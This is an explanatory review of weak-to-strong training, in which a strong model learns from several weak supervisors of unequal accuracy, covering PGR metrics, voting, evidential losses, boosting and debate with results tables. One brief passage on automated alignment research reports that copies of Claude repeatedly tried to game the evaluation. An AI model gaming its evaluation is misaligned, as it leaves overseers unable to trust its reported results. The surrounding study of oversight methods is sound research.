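# Training a strong model on labels from several weak supervisors of different strength

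## Weak supervisors, strong students and the measures of success

Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a capable AI model, the strong student, on labels produced by less capable models, its weak supervisors. AI safety researchers study it as a stand-in for a problem they expect to face later. Developers now steer language models largely by having people compare a model's answers and then training the model to give the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, they probably can't, and their labels will contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. Researchers can create a version of that situation today by having small models supervise large ones on tasks with known answers, which they can use to check the results.

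Most of this work uses a single supervisor. In practice there are many human supervisors, and some know more than others, so an obvious extension is to give the student several supervisors of different accuracy, at once or in turn. Does the student then do better than it would have with the best single supervisor, and does it keep improving as the supervisors become more numerous and varied? The answers depend heavily on what the student is compared with, and published papers do not all make the same comparison.

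### The standard experiment

The set-up comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took tasks with known answers and went through three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then predicts labels for examples it has not seen.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those predictions.
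3. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the supervision has no errors.

The supervisor's predictions can be used as soft or hard labels. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the soft label is 0.7 and the hard label is "yes". Burns and colleagues used soft labels for their language tasks and hard labels for chess, where the label was the move the weak model rated most likely. Soft labels preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, which is useful when reconciling predictions from several supervisors.

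They summarise the outcome as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative number. Because PGR is a ratio, it can look impressive even when the student has barely improved. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical-exam test in which the supervisor scored 25.7 percent and the ceiling was only 27.6, so a gain of 0.3 of a point gave a PGR of about 0.18. The raw scores are therefore worth checking whenever a paper leads with PGR.

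### Why the student might exceed its supervisor, or copy it

It is surprising that a student can outperform its supervisor, because training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. A student that reproduced every label would have a PGR of zero.

There is reason for hope because a large pretrained model may already represent the distinction that the task calls for, in which case the labels only have to elicit it. EleutherAI, an open-source research group, reasons in Bayesian terms that although the data favour the supervisor's flawed rule over the true one, the student starts with a higher prior on the true one. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this idea mathematically for a student that is a two-layer neural network. It assumes that pretraining has already given the student knowledge of the relevant task subspaces, so it explains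 how weak labels could draw out such knowledge but not whether a given language model has it.

Burns and colleagues found that students also copied some of their supervisors' errors, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak takes true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the student's error and likewise concludes that the student should not train for too long. It also concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated.

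How much the student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of error. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple linear classifiers on a science-question dataset. In one condition, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could imitate it exactly, and the student barely improved on it. In another, they flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's, and the student became far more accurate than the labels. Random mistakes have no pattern for the student to learn, so they largely cancel out. Using several supervisors may help for a related reason. If their mistakes differ, the combination may leave the student less of a pattern to copy.

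A more direct remedy changes the training objective. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for agreeing with its own predicted class:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ)

Here s is the student's predicted probability, w is the supervisor's label, and ŝ is s rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The cut-off for rounding moves so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits the balanced two-class tasks in the experiments but would need changing for other tasks.

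The formula amounts to training on a blended target, (1 − α)w + αŝ. If the supervisor's label is 0.3, the student predicts 0.8 (which rounds to 1) and α is 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the label has changed from negative to weakly positive. This helps when the student is right to disagree, but it reinforces the mistake when the student is confidently wrong.

### What one supervisor can achieve

The original experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language datasets, students almost always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40 percent when supervisor and student were close in size. Training through intermediate-size models helped with the wider gaps. On reward modelling, which means predicting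 which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. This is a concern because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers train assistants. The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students.

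EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. PGR was positive on 21 of the 25 datasets. On the other four, every model was nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private models. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of those 21 datasets, but neither significance test reached the usual threshold (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This contradicts the original result only weakly at most, because the original gains came mainly from much wider gaps in model size.

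A positive PGR is also less dependable when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data the supervisor learned from and the data it labels. Jeon and colleagues trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label photographs corrupted by blur, noise, frost and other effects. On 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor.

By 2026 the best results with a single supervisor are far higher than the early ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, which of the supervisor's labels are correct, and trains the student only on those predicted to be correct. It reports results in several domains that nearly match training on true labels. Earlier attempts at filtering mostly had disappointing results. Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels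 stopped helping once the labels were 70 to 80 percent accurate, and EleutherAI got poor results from dropping labels that didn't match a simple classifier's predictions.

Anthropic had its model Claude look for better ways to use weak models as teachers. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) has since extended this work to other alignment problems. In the original experiment, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days on a chat-preference task, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising one of 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days. The best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The copies also tried repeatedly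 to game the evaluation. One supervisor can therefore be enough for a PGR close to 1, at least with small models and a method found through an extensive search on the task. Methods that use several supervisors should be compared with this result.

### Four things to beat

With one supervisor, "did the student beat its supervisor?" has one meaning. With several, it has at least four:

- Did the student beat the supervisors' average? This is the lowest bar. It shows that the student does better than a supervisor picked at random would on average, which is a fair comparison if nobody can tell which supervisor is best.
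- Did it beat the best supervisor?
- Did it beat the combined supervisor, the single prediction one gets by averaging the supervisors' outputs, weighting them or taking a vote? If it didn't, one could use the vote and skip the student.
- Did it beat the best-supervisor student, meaning the same large model trained on the labels of the most accurate supervisor alone? This comparison shows whether the other supervisors contributed anything.

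Beating the best supervisor implies beating the average, but otherwise passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing another. The gap between the best supervisor and the student trained on its labels is easy to underestimate. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained five small models with different architectures on science questions to serve as supervisors. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from 0.685 to 0.731, and the ceiling was 0.898. The researchers first trained a separate student on each supervisor's labels. The weakest supervisor's student scored 0.775, above all five supervisors, and the strongest supervisor's student scored 0.832. A student trained on all five supervisors' labels could therefore score 0.80, beating every supervisor, and still do worse than a student trained on the strongest supervisor's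 labels alone.

The most accurate supervisor may not be the most useful one. When Cui and colleagues added the confidence loss, the student of the fourth-most-accurate supervisor scored 0.841 and the student of the most accurate scored 0.838, although this difference is well within the variation between runs.

The comparison should also hold the number of labelled examples fixed. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that this number alone can determine whether a student outperforms its supervisor, and that the gain appears at an intermediate number of weak labels and collapses when there are too many. If three supervisors each label a fresh batch, the student sees three times as much data, so a change in its score may have nothing to do with the variety of its supervisors.

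### Two ways to compute PGR with several supervisors

PGR is defined for a single supervisor score, so papers with several supervisors adapt it in different ways. Cui and colleagues compute a separate PGR against each supervisor and average the results. Jeon and colleagues compute one PGR from the supervisors' mean accuracy.

Suppose three supervisors score 60, 65 and 80, the ceiling is 90, and the student scores 78. The supervisors' mean is 68.3, so the method of Jeon and colleagues gives (78 − 68.3) / (90 − 68.3), or about 0.45. Against the three supervisors separately, PGR is 0.60, 0.52 and −0.20, which the method of Cui and colleagues averages to about 0.31. Both results are positive, although the student is two points worse than the best supervisor. Only the PGR of −0.20 against that supervisor shows this, so a positive PGR for a multi-supervisor method does not establish that the student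 beat the best supervisor.

The student can also be compared with a majority vote of the three supervisors. If the task has two classes and the supervisors make their errors independently, the vote is right 76.6 percent of the time. The student, at 78 percent, is more accurate than the vote but less accurate than the best supervisor. The vote is also less accurate than the best supervisor, because the two weaker supervisors can outvote it.

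The two conventions can even give opposite signs. If the best supervisor scores 88 instead of 80 and nothing else changes, PGR from the mean is 0.37, but the average of the separate PGRs is −1.29, because the student's ten-point shortfall against the best supervisor is divided by a gap of only two points. The choice of convention matters little when the supervisors are close in strength, as in the experiment of Cui and colleagues, but a great deal when they are far apart.

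Measuring PGR from the supervisors' mean accuracy can also make extra supervisors appear to help when they don't. Suppose a fourth supervisor that scores 55 joins the original three, and the student learns nothing from it and stays at 78. The mean drops to 65, and PGR rises from 0.45 to 0.52. PGR can rise as supervisors are added simply because the new ones are less accurate, so it is safer to plot the student's raw accuracy.

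### When supervisors differ in strength

Supervisors have graded strength when they differ in accuracy on the examples they label. Experimenters can vary several things, but only some of them reliably produce differences in accuracy.

Model size is mostly a good guide to a supervisor's strength within one model family, but a poor one across families. In the experiment of Cui and colleagues, GPT2-Large, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 0.717, while the larger Pythia-1.4B scored 0.685. Their five supervisors count as graded in strength, but only mildly, since their scores span less than five points. That spread comes more from differences between model families than from size.

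Changing only the random seed gives supervisors that make somewhat different errors at about the same overall accuracy. In the main experiments of Jeon and colleagues, the supervisors differed by seed and training settings and came within two points of one another on familiar data. Their accuracy varied more under distribution shift. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it averaged 43.8 percent with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.8 points on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with no shift. The experimenters could not have told from the scores on familiar data which supervisors to prefer.

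A supervisor trained on fewer or noisier examples will usually be weaker overall. One trained on a different part of the problem becomes a specialist, as when Jeon and colleagues trained separate supervisors on images from different hospitals. Specialists complicate the idea of a best supervisor. If two supervisors are each 90 percent accurate on a different half of the examples and 60 percent accurate on the rest, both are 75 percent accurate overall, so they are equally strong by that measure. But on any particular example one is much more reliable than the other, and a method that always picked the more reliable one would have labels that are 90 percent correct.

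## Averaging and voting over several supervisors' labels

The simplest way to use several supervisors is to train the student on their vote or their averaged probabilities. A vote can be more accurate than every individual supervisor, but when the supervisors differ in strength, it can easily be less accurate than the best one.

### When a vote beats the best supervisor

Suppose three supervisors label a two-class example and make their errors independently. If their accuracies are p₁, p₂ and p₃, at least two of them are right with probability

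p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

When three supervisors are 70, 65 and 60 percent accurate, their majority vote is 71.9 percent accurate, about two points better than the best supervisor. When they are 80, 60 and 60 percent accurate, the vote is 74.4 percent accurate, almost six points worse than the best. In the second case, the two weaker supervisors correctly outvote the best one on 7.2 percent of examples and wrongly outvote it on 12.8 percent.

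*More, better or different?* (2024) reviews a theorem that a group with unequal accuracies votes correctly more often than a group of the same size and average accuracy whose members are equally accurate. For example, three supervisors at 66.7 percent each have the same average as a group at 80, 60 and 60, but their vote is right 74.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than the unequal group's. The unequal group's vote looks bad only because its best member, at 80 percent, is much harder to beat than a supervisor at 66.7 percent.

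If each supervisor's accuracy is known, the votes can be weighted. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts, that the best rule for independent supervisors gives each a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the supervisor's accuracy. A supervisor at 80 percent gets a weight of 1.39 and one at 60 percent gets 0.41. Two or three supervisors at 60 percent therefore can't outvote the one at 80, and the weighted vote always matches the stronger supervisor's label. Four can outvote it if they are unanimous, but adding them raises the accuracy of the weighted vote only to 80.5 percent, half a point above the stronger supervisor alone. An unweighted vote among the same five is right only 75.2 percent of the time, and without true labels it may be hard to do better, because the weights depend on accuracies that nobody has measured.

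Averaging soft labels works like a weighted vote in which each supervisor's confidence sets its weight. If three supervisors assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 to the correct answer, the majority vote is wrong but the average, 0.57, is right. This helps as long as confident supervisors tend to be correct, but a weak supervisor that is always confident gets the same extra influence.

Assuming that supervisors make independent errors can overstate the benefit of voting. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a majority vote over answers read from each of the last three layers of a small chat model. The last layer was right 74.9 percent of the time, and the other two 68.3 and 69.0 percent. With independent errors, the vote would have been right about 79 percent of the time, but it scored 71.7 percent,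 below the last layer alone. This is an extreme case because layers of one network share most of their computation, but supervisors trained on the same data will also share some mistakes.

### What a student learns from mixed labels

Nobody has to compute the vote explicitly. If the experimenter pools labels from several supervisors without marking who gave which, the student cannot predict a particular supervisor's answer, only the mixture. Suppose two supervisors label an example "yes" and one labels it "no". If the student gives "yes" a probability of s, its average loss is

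−(2/3) log s − (1/3) log(1 − s)

which is lowest at s = 2/3. More generally, cross-entropy training pulls the student's probabilities towards the average of the supervisors' label distributions.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes models trained on the outputs of many experts. If such a model answers by sampling from its probabilities, it performs exactly as well as the experts do on average, so it can never beat the best of them. If it always gives its most probable answer, it acts as a majority vote and may beat them all. In the example above, sampling would produce "yes" two times in three, while the most probable answer is always "yes". Classification experiments score the student's most probable answer, so a student trained on mixed labels has the benefits and drawbacks of a majority vote.

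The same proof technique applies to supervisors with different specialties. Suppose each of three supervisors is always right on its own third of a two-class task and guesses at random on the rest, so that each is right two-thirds of the time. On every example, one supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and the other two give it 1/2. The average is 2/3, so the top choice is always right. This result relies on random guesses that cancel out over unlimited data, which limits what it implies for weak-to-strong training. A real supervisor labels each example once and will often make consistent errors outside its specialty.

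Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below some limit. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always played their top choice. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where presumably many players blunder but in different ways. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less varied data.

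The theory assumes a learner that has unlimited data and can fit any function. Such a learner would only match the combined supervisor. To do better, the student has to draw on its pretraining, as it does with a single supervisor. Voting could then remove some errors from the labels, and pretraining could separately help the student avoid copying the errors that remain.

### Three ways to train on several labels

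Cui and colleagues had every supervisor label every example and compared several ways of using the results. The plainest is to compute the student's loss against each supervisor's label and add up the losses:

loss = Σᵢ λᵢ · CE(s, wᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the label from supervisor i and λᵢ is a weight fixed in advance. In classification, cross-entropy is linear in its target, so if the weights sum to one, the formula equals CE(s, Σᵢ λᵢwᵢ), the loss against the weighted average of the labels.

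Taking a vote and training on the winning label discards the size of the majority, so a three-to-two split is treated the same as a unanimous label. Training on each supervisor's label separately keeps this information. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches for human annotators in *To Aggregate or Not?* and concluded that separate labels work better than aggregated ones when the labels are very noisy or there are few annotators. Both conditions are common in weak-to-strong experiments.

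Combining labels is harder for text generation, because supervisors may generate different sequences and there is no obvious way to average two sentences. One method sums the losses, training the student on each supervisor's sequence in turn. A second method, joint decoding, picks a single sequence as the student's target. Each supervisor generates its five most probable outputs as candidates, and every supervisor scores each candidate by the probability it assigns to that sequence. The candidate with the highest weighted total becomes the target.

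Cui and colleagues' third method adapts evidential learning from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018). An evidential classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, rather than a single probability for each class. The distribution has one positive parameter αₖ for each class k. The mean probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger α₀ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean. With two classes, parameters of (8, 2) and of (80, 20) both give "yes" a mean probability of 0.8, but the second pair represents much less uncertainty about that figure. Cui and colleagues treat the supervisors as a small sample from a wider population of opinion, and train the student to predict the distribution underlying that sample.

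When a supervisor labels an example as class y, the student's loss is

loss(α, y) = log α₀ − log α_y + c · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

The first two terms together equal minus the logarithm of α_y/α₀, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the mean. Only the last term can distinguish (8, 2) from (80, 20). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and Dir(1, …, 1) is the flat distribution, which represents no evidence. The parameters α̃ are the student's, except that the entry for class y is reset to 1. The last term therefore penalises evidence for the classes that the supervisor did not choose, with a coefficient c that rises during training.

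Suppose four of five supervisors label an example "yes". The parameter pairs (8, 2) and (80, 20) fit these labels equally well on average, but the penalty, before multiplication by c, averages 0.40 for the first pair and 2.32 for the second. So where supervisors disagree, the loss discourages the student from accumulating much evidence for either label.

To use soft labels, one computes this loss for every possible class and weights each by the probability that the supervisor gave it:

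loss = Σᵢ λᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ · loss(α, k)

The auxiliary confidence loss takes the same form, with the student's own predicted class as the label.

The penalty may not have the same effect with weak supervisors as it did originally. Sensoy and colleagues had true labels, so it applied to evidence for wrong answers. When a weak supervisor's label is wrong, the penalty applies to evidence for the right answer. Sensoy and colleagues also found this version of the loss less stable than one based on squared error, which they preferred. Whether the penalty helps with weak supervisors therefore has to be tested.

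### Classification with three and five supervisors

The main classification test used the science questions from the SciQ dataset. The student was Qwen-7B, with a ceiling of 0.898. It trained on 5,000 examples whether one supervisor labelled them or all five did. The results include FlyingSquid, a label model, as a baseline. The figures in brackets are the supervisors' own accuracies. Each student's score is the mean of three runs, with standard deviations mostly between 0.004 and 0.012.

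| Source of the student's labels | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large alone (0.717) | 0.808 | 0.828 |
| OPT-1.3B alone (0.699) | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Pythia-1.4B alone (0.685) | 0.775 | 0.793 |
| BLOOM-1B1 alone (0.729) | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| TinyLlama alone (0.731) | 0.832 | 0.838 |
| First three, summed losses | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| First three, FlyingSquid | 0.809 | 0.825 |
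| First three, evidential | 0.819 | 0.850 |
| All five, summed losses | 0.832 | 0.853 |
| All five, FlyingSquid | 0.832 | 0.855 |
| All five, evidential | 0.831 | 0.866 |

All of these students beat every supervisor, so they pass the first two tests easily. The comparison with single-supervisor students is much closer. With the confidence loss, summing the losses of three supervisors gave 0.831. That is level with the student of GPT2-Large, the most accurate of the three supervisors, but a point below the student trained on OPT-1.3B's labels alone (0.841). The evidential method reached 0.850, but its lead over OPT-1.3B's student is smaller than that student's standard deviation (0.012).

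The result is clearer with five supervisors. The evidential student scored 0.866, against 0.838 for the student trained on the best supervisor's labels and 0.843 for the best student trained on any single supervisor's labels. The evidential method therefore closed about two-fifths of the 0.055 gap between the best single-supervisor student and the ceiling. Summing the losses gave 0.853, about 0.01 above the best single-supervisor student, so simple averaging achieved roughly half of the improvement.

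The gains from combining five supervisors depend on the confidence loss. Without it, the three ways of combining their labels gave 0.831 to 0.832, and TinyLlama's labels alone gave 0.832. Combining three supervisors without it gave about a point more than the best of their separate students. Only the evidential method's results suggest that averaged labels and the confidence loss reinforce each other. This could happen because an average on a disputed example is close to 0.5, where the student's own prediction can easily tip the target. With five supervisors, the confidence loss added 0.035 under the evidential method and 0.021 with summed losses, compared with an average of 0.020 for single-supervisor students.

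The evidential method's PGR, averaged over the supervisors, was 0.756 with three supervisors and 0.828 with five. Cui and colleagues compare the five-supervisor result with 0.714, the PGR of the student trained on OPT-1.3B's labels, and call this a relative gain of 16 percent over the best single model. BLOOM-1B1's student was slightly more accurate than OPT-1.3B's, but its PGR was only 0.677 because BLOOM-1B1 was a stronger supervisor and left a smaller gap to recover.

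Cui and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the supervisors' majority vote, so whether the evidential student beat it must be inferred. If the five supervisors had made independent errors, their vote would have been right about 85 percent of the time. They agreed with one another on about 75 percent of the test examples. The paper calls this low, but supervisors with these accuracies and independent errors would have agreed on only about 59 percent, so they must have shared many mistakes. The vote's accuracy was therefore probably well below 85 percent, and the evidential student, at 86.6 percent, very likely beat it.

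A second dataset gives stronger support for the evidential method with only three supervisors. On CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reading comprehension, the supervisors scored 0.642, 0.642 and 0.654, and the ceiling was 0.847. With the confidence loss, their separate students scored 0.651, 0.704 and 0.731. The evidential student scored 0.760, with a PGR of 0.571 against 0.399 for the best single-supervisor student, while FlyingSquid scored 0.706. The student that scored 0.731 learned from Pythia-1.4B, the most accurate supervisor, so the evidential method beats training on the best supervisor alone by almost three points, several times the variation between runs. It also beats the 0.71 that a vote among the supervisors would score if their errors were independent. Without the confidence loss, the advantage again mostly disappears, with the evidential student at 0.694 and the best single-supervisor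 student at 0.687.

### Slot filling, and how one supervisor can spoil the choice

The text-generation task was slot filling, extracting details from a request to a home assistant. Given "remind me about my business meeting at 3 and 45 pm", the model should return "3 and 45 pm" as the time. The score, SLU-F1, gives partial credit for near matches. The supervisors were the same five types of small model, with scores from 0.651 to 0.680. The student was Llama-2-7B, with a ceiling of 0.748. Both supervisors and student trained on only 2,000 requests.

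Pythia-1.4B was the most accurate supervisor, and its student, at 0.702 without the confidence loss, was the best of the single-supervisor students.

| Method | Three supervisors, without / with confidence loss | Five supervisors, without / with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Summed losses | 0.711 / 0.694 | 0.716 / 0.694 |
| Joint decoding | 0.703 / 0.704 | 0.671 / 0.675 |
| Evidential | 0.712 / 0.714 | 0.718 / 0.721 |

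The evidential student with five supervisors scored 0.721, four points above the best supervisor and about two above the student trained on that supervisor alone. Its average PGR was 0.668. A student trained on plain summed losses, without the confidence loss, scored 0.716, a small difference given standard deviations of 0.013 for the evidential method and 0.010 for summed losses. Adding the confidence loss lowered the summed-loss score by about two points. On this task, then, having several supervisors mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Further training on the supervisors' preferences among the student's own outputs raised the evidential score only slightly, to 0.724.

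Joint decoding, by contrast, did worse with more supervisors. With three, it matched the student trained on the best supervisor's labels. With five, it fell to 0.671 without the confidence loss, which is below the best supervisor. It still beat the supervisors' average, but by less than half a point. Its PGR fell from 0.434 to 0.037.

Cui and colleagues traced the fall by adding the last two supervisors one at a time. With BLOOM-1B1 as a fourth, the score rose to 0.711. It was 0.706 when TinyLlama was added only to propose sequences, and 0.671 when TinyLlama also scored them. Allowing each supervisor ten proposals, which gave TinyLlama more bad candidates to choose from, reduced the score further, to 0.650. The paper attributes the drop to TinyLlama's poor performance on the task, but TinyLlama's own score was 0.676, the second-highest of the five. It was evidently good at producing answers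 but bad at ranking them, which a supervisor's accuracy would not have revealed. Summed losses avoid the problem because no supervisor affects which of the others' answers the student sees.

The weights deserve a closer look too. In classification Cui and colleagues gave the supervisors equal weight. In slot filling they fixed the weights by what they call the performance of the supervisors:

| Supervisor | Own score | PGR of its student, with confidence loss | Weight |
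|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.665 | 0.367 | 0.3 |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 0.651 | 0.337 | 0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.680 | 0.173 | 0.2 |
| GPT2-Large | 0.660 | 0.150 | 0.1 |
| TinyLlama | 0.676 | −0.250 | 0.1 |

The least accurate supervisor has one of the two largest weights, but the weights are in exactly the same order as the students' PGR. Computing that PGR requires true labels, which would not be available in the situation these experiments simulate. The results do not depend much on having it, however. With equal weights, the evidential student scored 0.715, still above the best-supervisor student, though with a standard deviation of 0.019. Weighting each supervisor by its confidence in each example gave only 0.687. Jeon and colleagues later developed a method that learns the weights while the student trains.

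Soft labels were essential for text. The supervisors and the student divide words into tokens differently, so Cui and colleagues multiplied a supervisor's token probabilities to get a probability for each word, then divided that among the student's tokens. When they instead trained the evidential student on the supervisors' words as hard labels, it scored 0.656, lower than the supervisors' average. Restoring the probability of each target token raised the score to 0.704. Spreading the remaining probability over the other tokens, in proportion to the student's own predictions, produced the rest of the gain.

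### Making several supervisors out of one model

The supervisors in these experiments came from five model families. Training the same small model several times would take fewer resources. Sang and colleagues tried this in work that appeared within months of the original OpenAI experiments. They used the small and medium versions of GPT-2 as supervisors and its larger versions as students, again on SciQ.

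The first method was bagging, which trains each copy of a model on a different random sample of the data and combines the copies by a vote. The copies are close to equal in strength, so this tests the effect of combining supervisors that make different errors, not supervisors of different strength. A vote among 17 copies of GPT-2 small raised label accuracy from 66.1 to 68.9 percent. Student accuracy rose from 65.9 to 67.8 percent for GPT-2 medium and from 67.6 to 68.8 percent for GPT-2 large, but stayed at 68.2 percent for the largest version. All three students were less accurate than the vote that trained them.

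Bagging did better with GPT-2 medium as the supervisor. A vote among seven copies raised label accuracy from 69.4 to 71.4 percent, and the two students' accuracy rose from 71.7 to 72.7 percent and from 73.0 to 73.8 percent. Both students were more accurate than the combined supervisor and than the students of a single supervisor, which are the closest comparison here to the best-supervisor student. But the gains over the single-supervisor students are about one point, and each score has a standard error of about one point on the test set of 2,000 examples.

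Sang and colleagues also combined classifiers trained on 13 different layers of GPT-2 medium. Their vote was slightly more accurate than the bagged vote, at 71.9 percent, but the students trained on it were slightly less accurate than those trained on the bagged vote, at 72.1 and 73.1 percent. Sang and colleagues suggest that resampling the data preserves more diversity among the supervisors. The differences are so small that it is hard to be sure they are real.

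Boosting produces supervisors that differ more clearly in strength. It trains models one after another, each with more emphasis on the examples that earlier models got wrong. With AdaBoost, the best-known version, the first supervisor was right 68.5 percent of the time, the second 63.8 percent and the third 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The later models concentrated on hard examples and failed to learn the task. The combined supervisor scored 68.6 percent, and the three students scored 67.1, 67.5 and 67.6 percent. Each student did worse than the best supervisor, the combined supervisor and the corresponding student trained without boosting. Gradient boosting, which fits each new model to the remaining error of the earlier ones, raised the combined supervisor to 69.5 percent, but its students scored lower, at 67.2, 68.8 and 67.9 percent. Only the second student did better than its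 counterpart trained without boosting.

One can also improve a single supervisor instead of adding more. Sang and colleagues took Qwen-1.8B-chat, which they had not trained on the task, and used Qwen-7B to give it background knowledge on each question. The supervisor's accuracy rose from 67.6 to 74.9 percent, and that of its student, also a Qwen-7B, rose from 82.6 to 84.8 percent. Taking a vote over 11 runs of the assisted supervisor raised label accuracy by another 1.9 points, to 76.8 percent, but raised the student's accuracy by only 0.3 points, to 85.1 percent. Perhaps the vote mostly removed errors that varied randomly between runs, which a student tends to average out anyway.

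### Giving each supervisor its own debate

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, directly compared supervisors that differ only by random seed with supervisors that have seen different evidence. They had two copies of Qwen-14B argue for opposite answers to a question over three turns. Next, they trained Qwen-7B supervisors with true labels on the question and the debate transcript, and trained a Qwen-14B student on the mean of four supervisors' soft labels. All four supervisors read the same debate in the seed-only version, while each read a different one in the other version. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

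| Source of the student's labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no debate | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| One supervisor with a debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Four supervisors, same debate | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
| Four supervisors, separate debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

Ensembles of supervisors that differed only in their random seed scored 0 to 0.2 points higher than a single supervisor, while ensembles whose supervisors used separate debates scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher. On SciQ, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 50 percent with one supervisor to 52.9 percent with different seeds and 76.5 percent with separate debates. In tests of larger ensembles on SciQ and Anthropic-HH, using more than four supervisors brought little improvement.

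The four supervisors should be about equally strong, so the student of one supervisor with a debate can reasonably stand in for the best-supervisor student. The student with separate debates passes that test on all four datasets. The other three tests are harder to settle because Lang and colleagues measure PGR from the accuracy of a supervisor trained without debates, and do not report how accurate the supervisors were with them. A supervisor that had read a debate between two copies of the student might be considerably more accurate than that baseline, or even more accurate than the student it trained.

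On Anthropic-HH, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, PGR doubled from 35 to 70 percent. This gain means little because even the ceiling accuracy was less than a percentage point above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Sang and colleagues had also tried debate, but it lowered their supervisor's accuracy from 67.6 percent to 64.2 percent after one round and 66.7 percent after three. The student's accuracy fell from 82.6 percent to 82.2 percent. Their supervisor was much smaller, at 1.8 billion parameters, and had not been trained to use a debate transcript. In one case it rejected a wrong answer when asked directly but accepted it after reading arguments on both sides.

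## Using supervisors in sequence

Supervisors in a vote usually train independently, but supervisors can also be trained in sequence. Boosting trains each new weak model on what the earlier ones got wrong, then combines them all. Bootstrapping trains a chain of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before it.

### How AdaBoost divides the work

AdaBoost, which made students worse when Sang and colleagues tried it, keeps a weight on every training example. The weights start equal. In each round, AdaBoost trains a model on the weighted examples and adds up the weights of those it gets wrong, which gives the weighted error ε. The model then receives a vote of

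α = ½ log((1 − ε) / ε)

AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and that of every other example by e^−α, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the weighted error ε is 0.2, the weights of misclassified examples double and the others halve before rescaling. The misclassified examples then make up half of the total weight, so an identical model would do no better than guessing, and the next model has to learn something new. Training stops when a model's weighted error reaches 0.5, where its vote α would be zero. The final label is the weighted vote of all the models.

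### Boosting token by token

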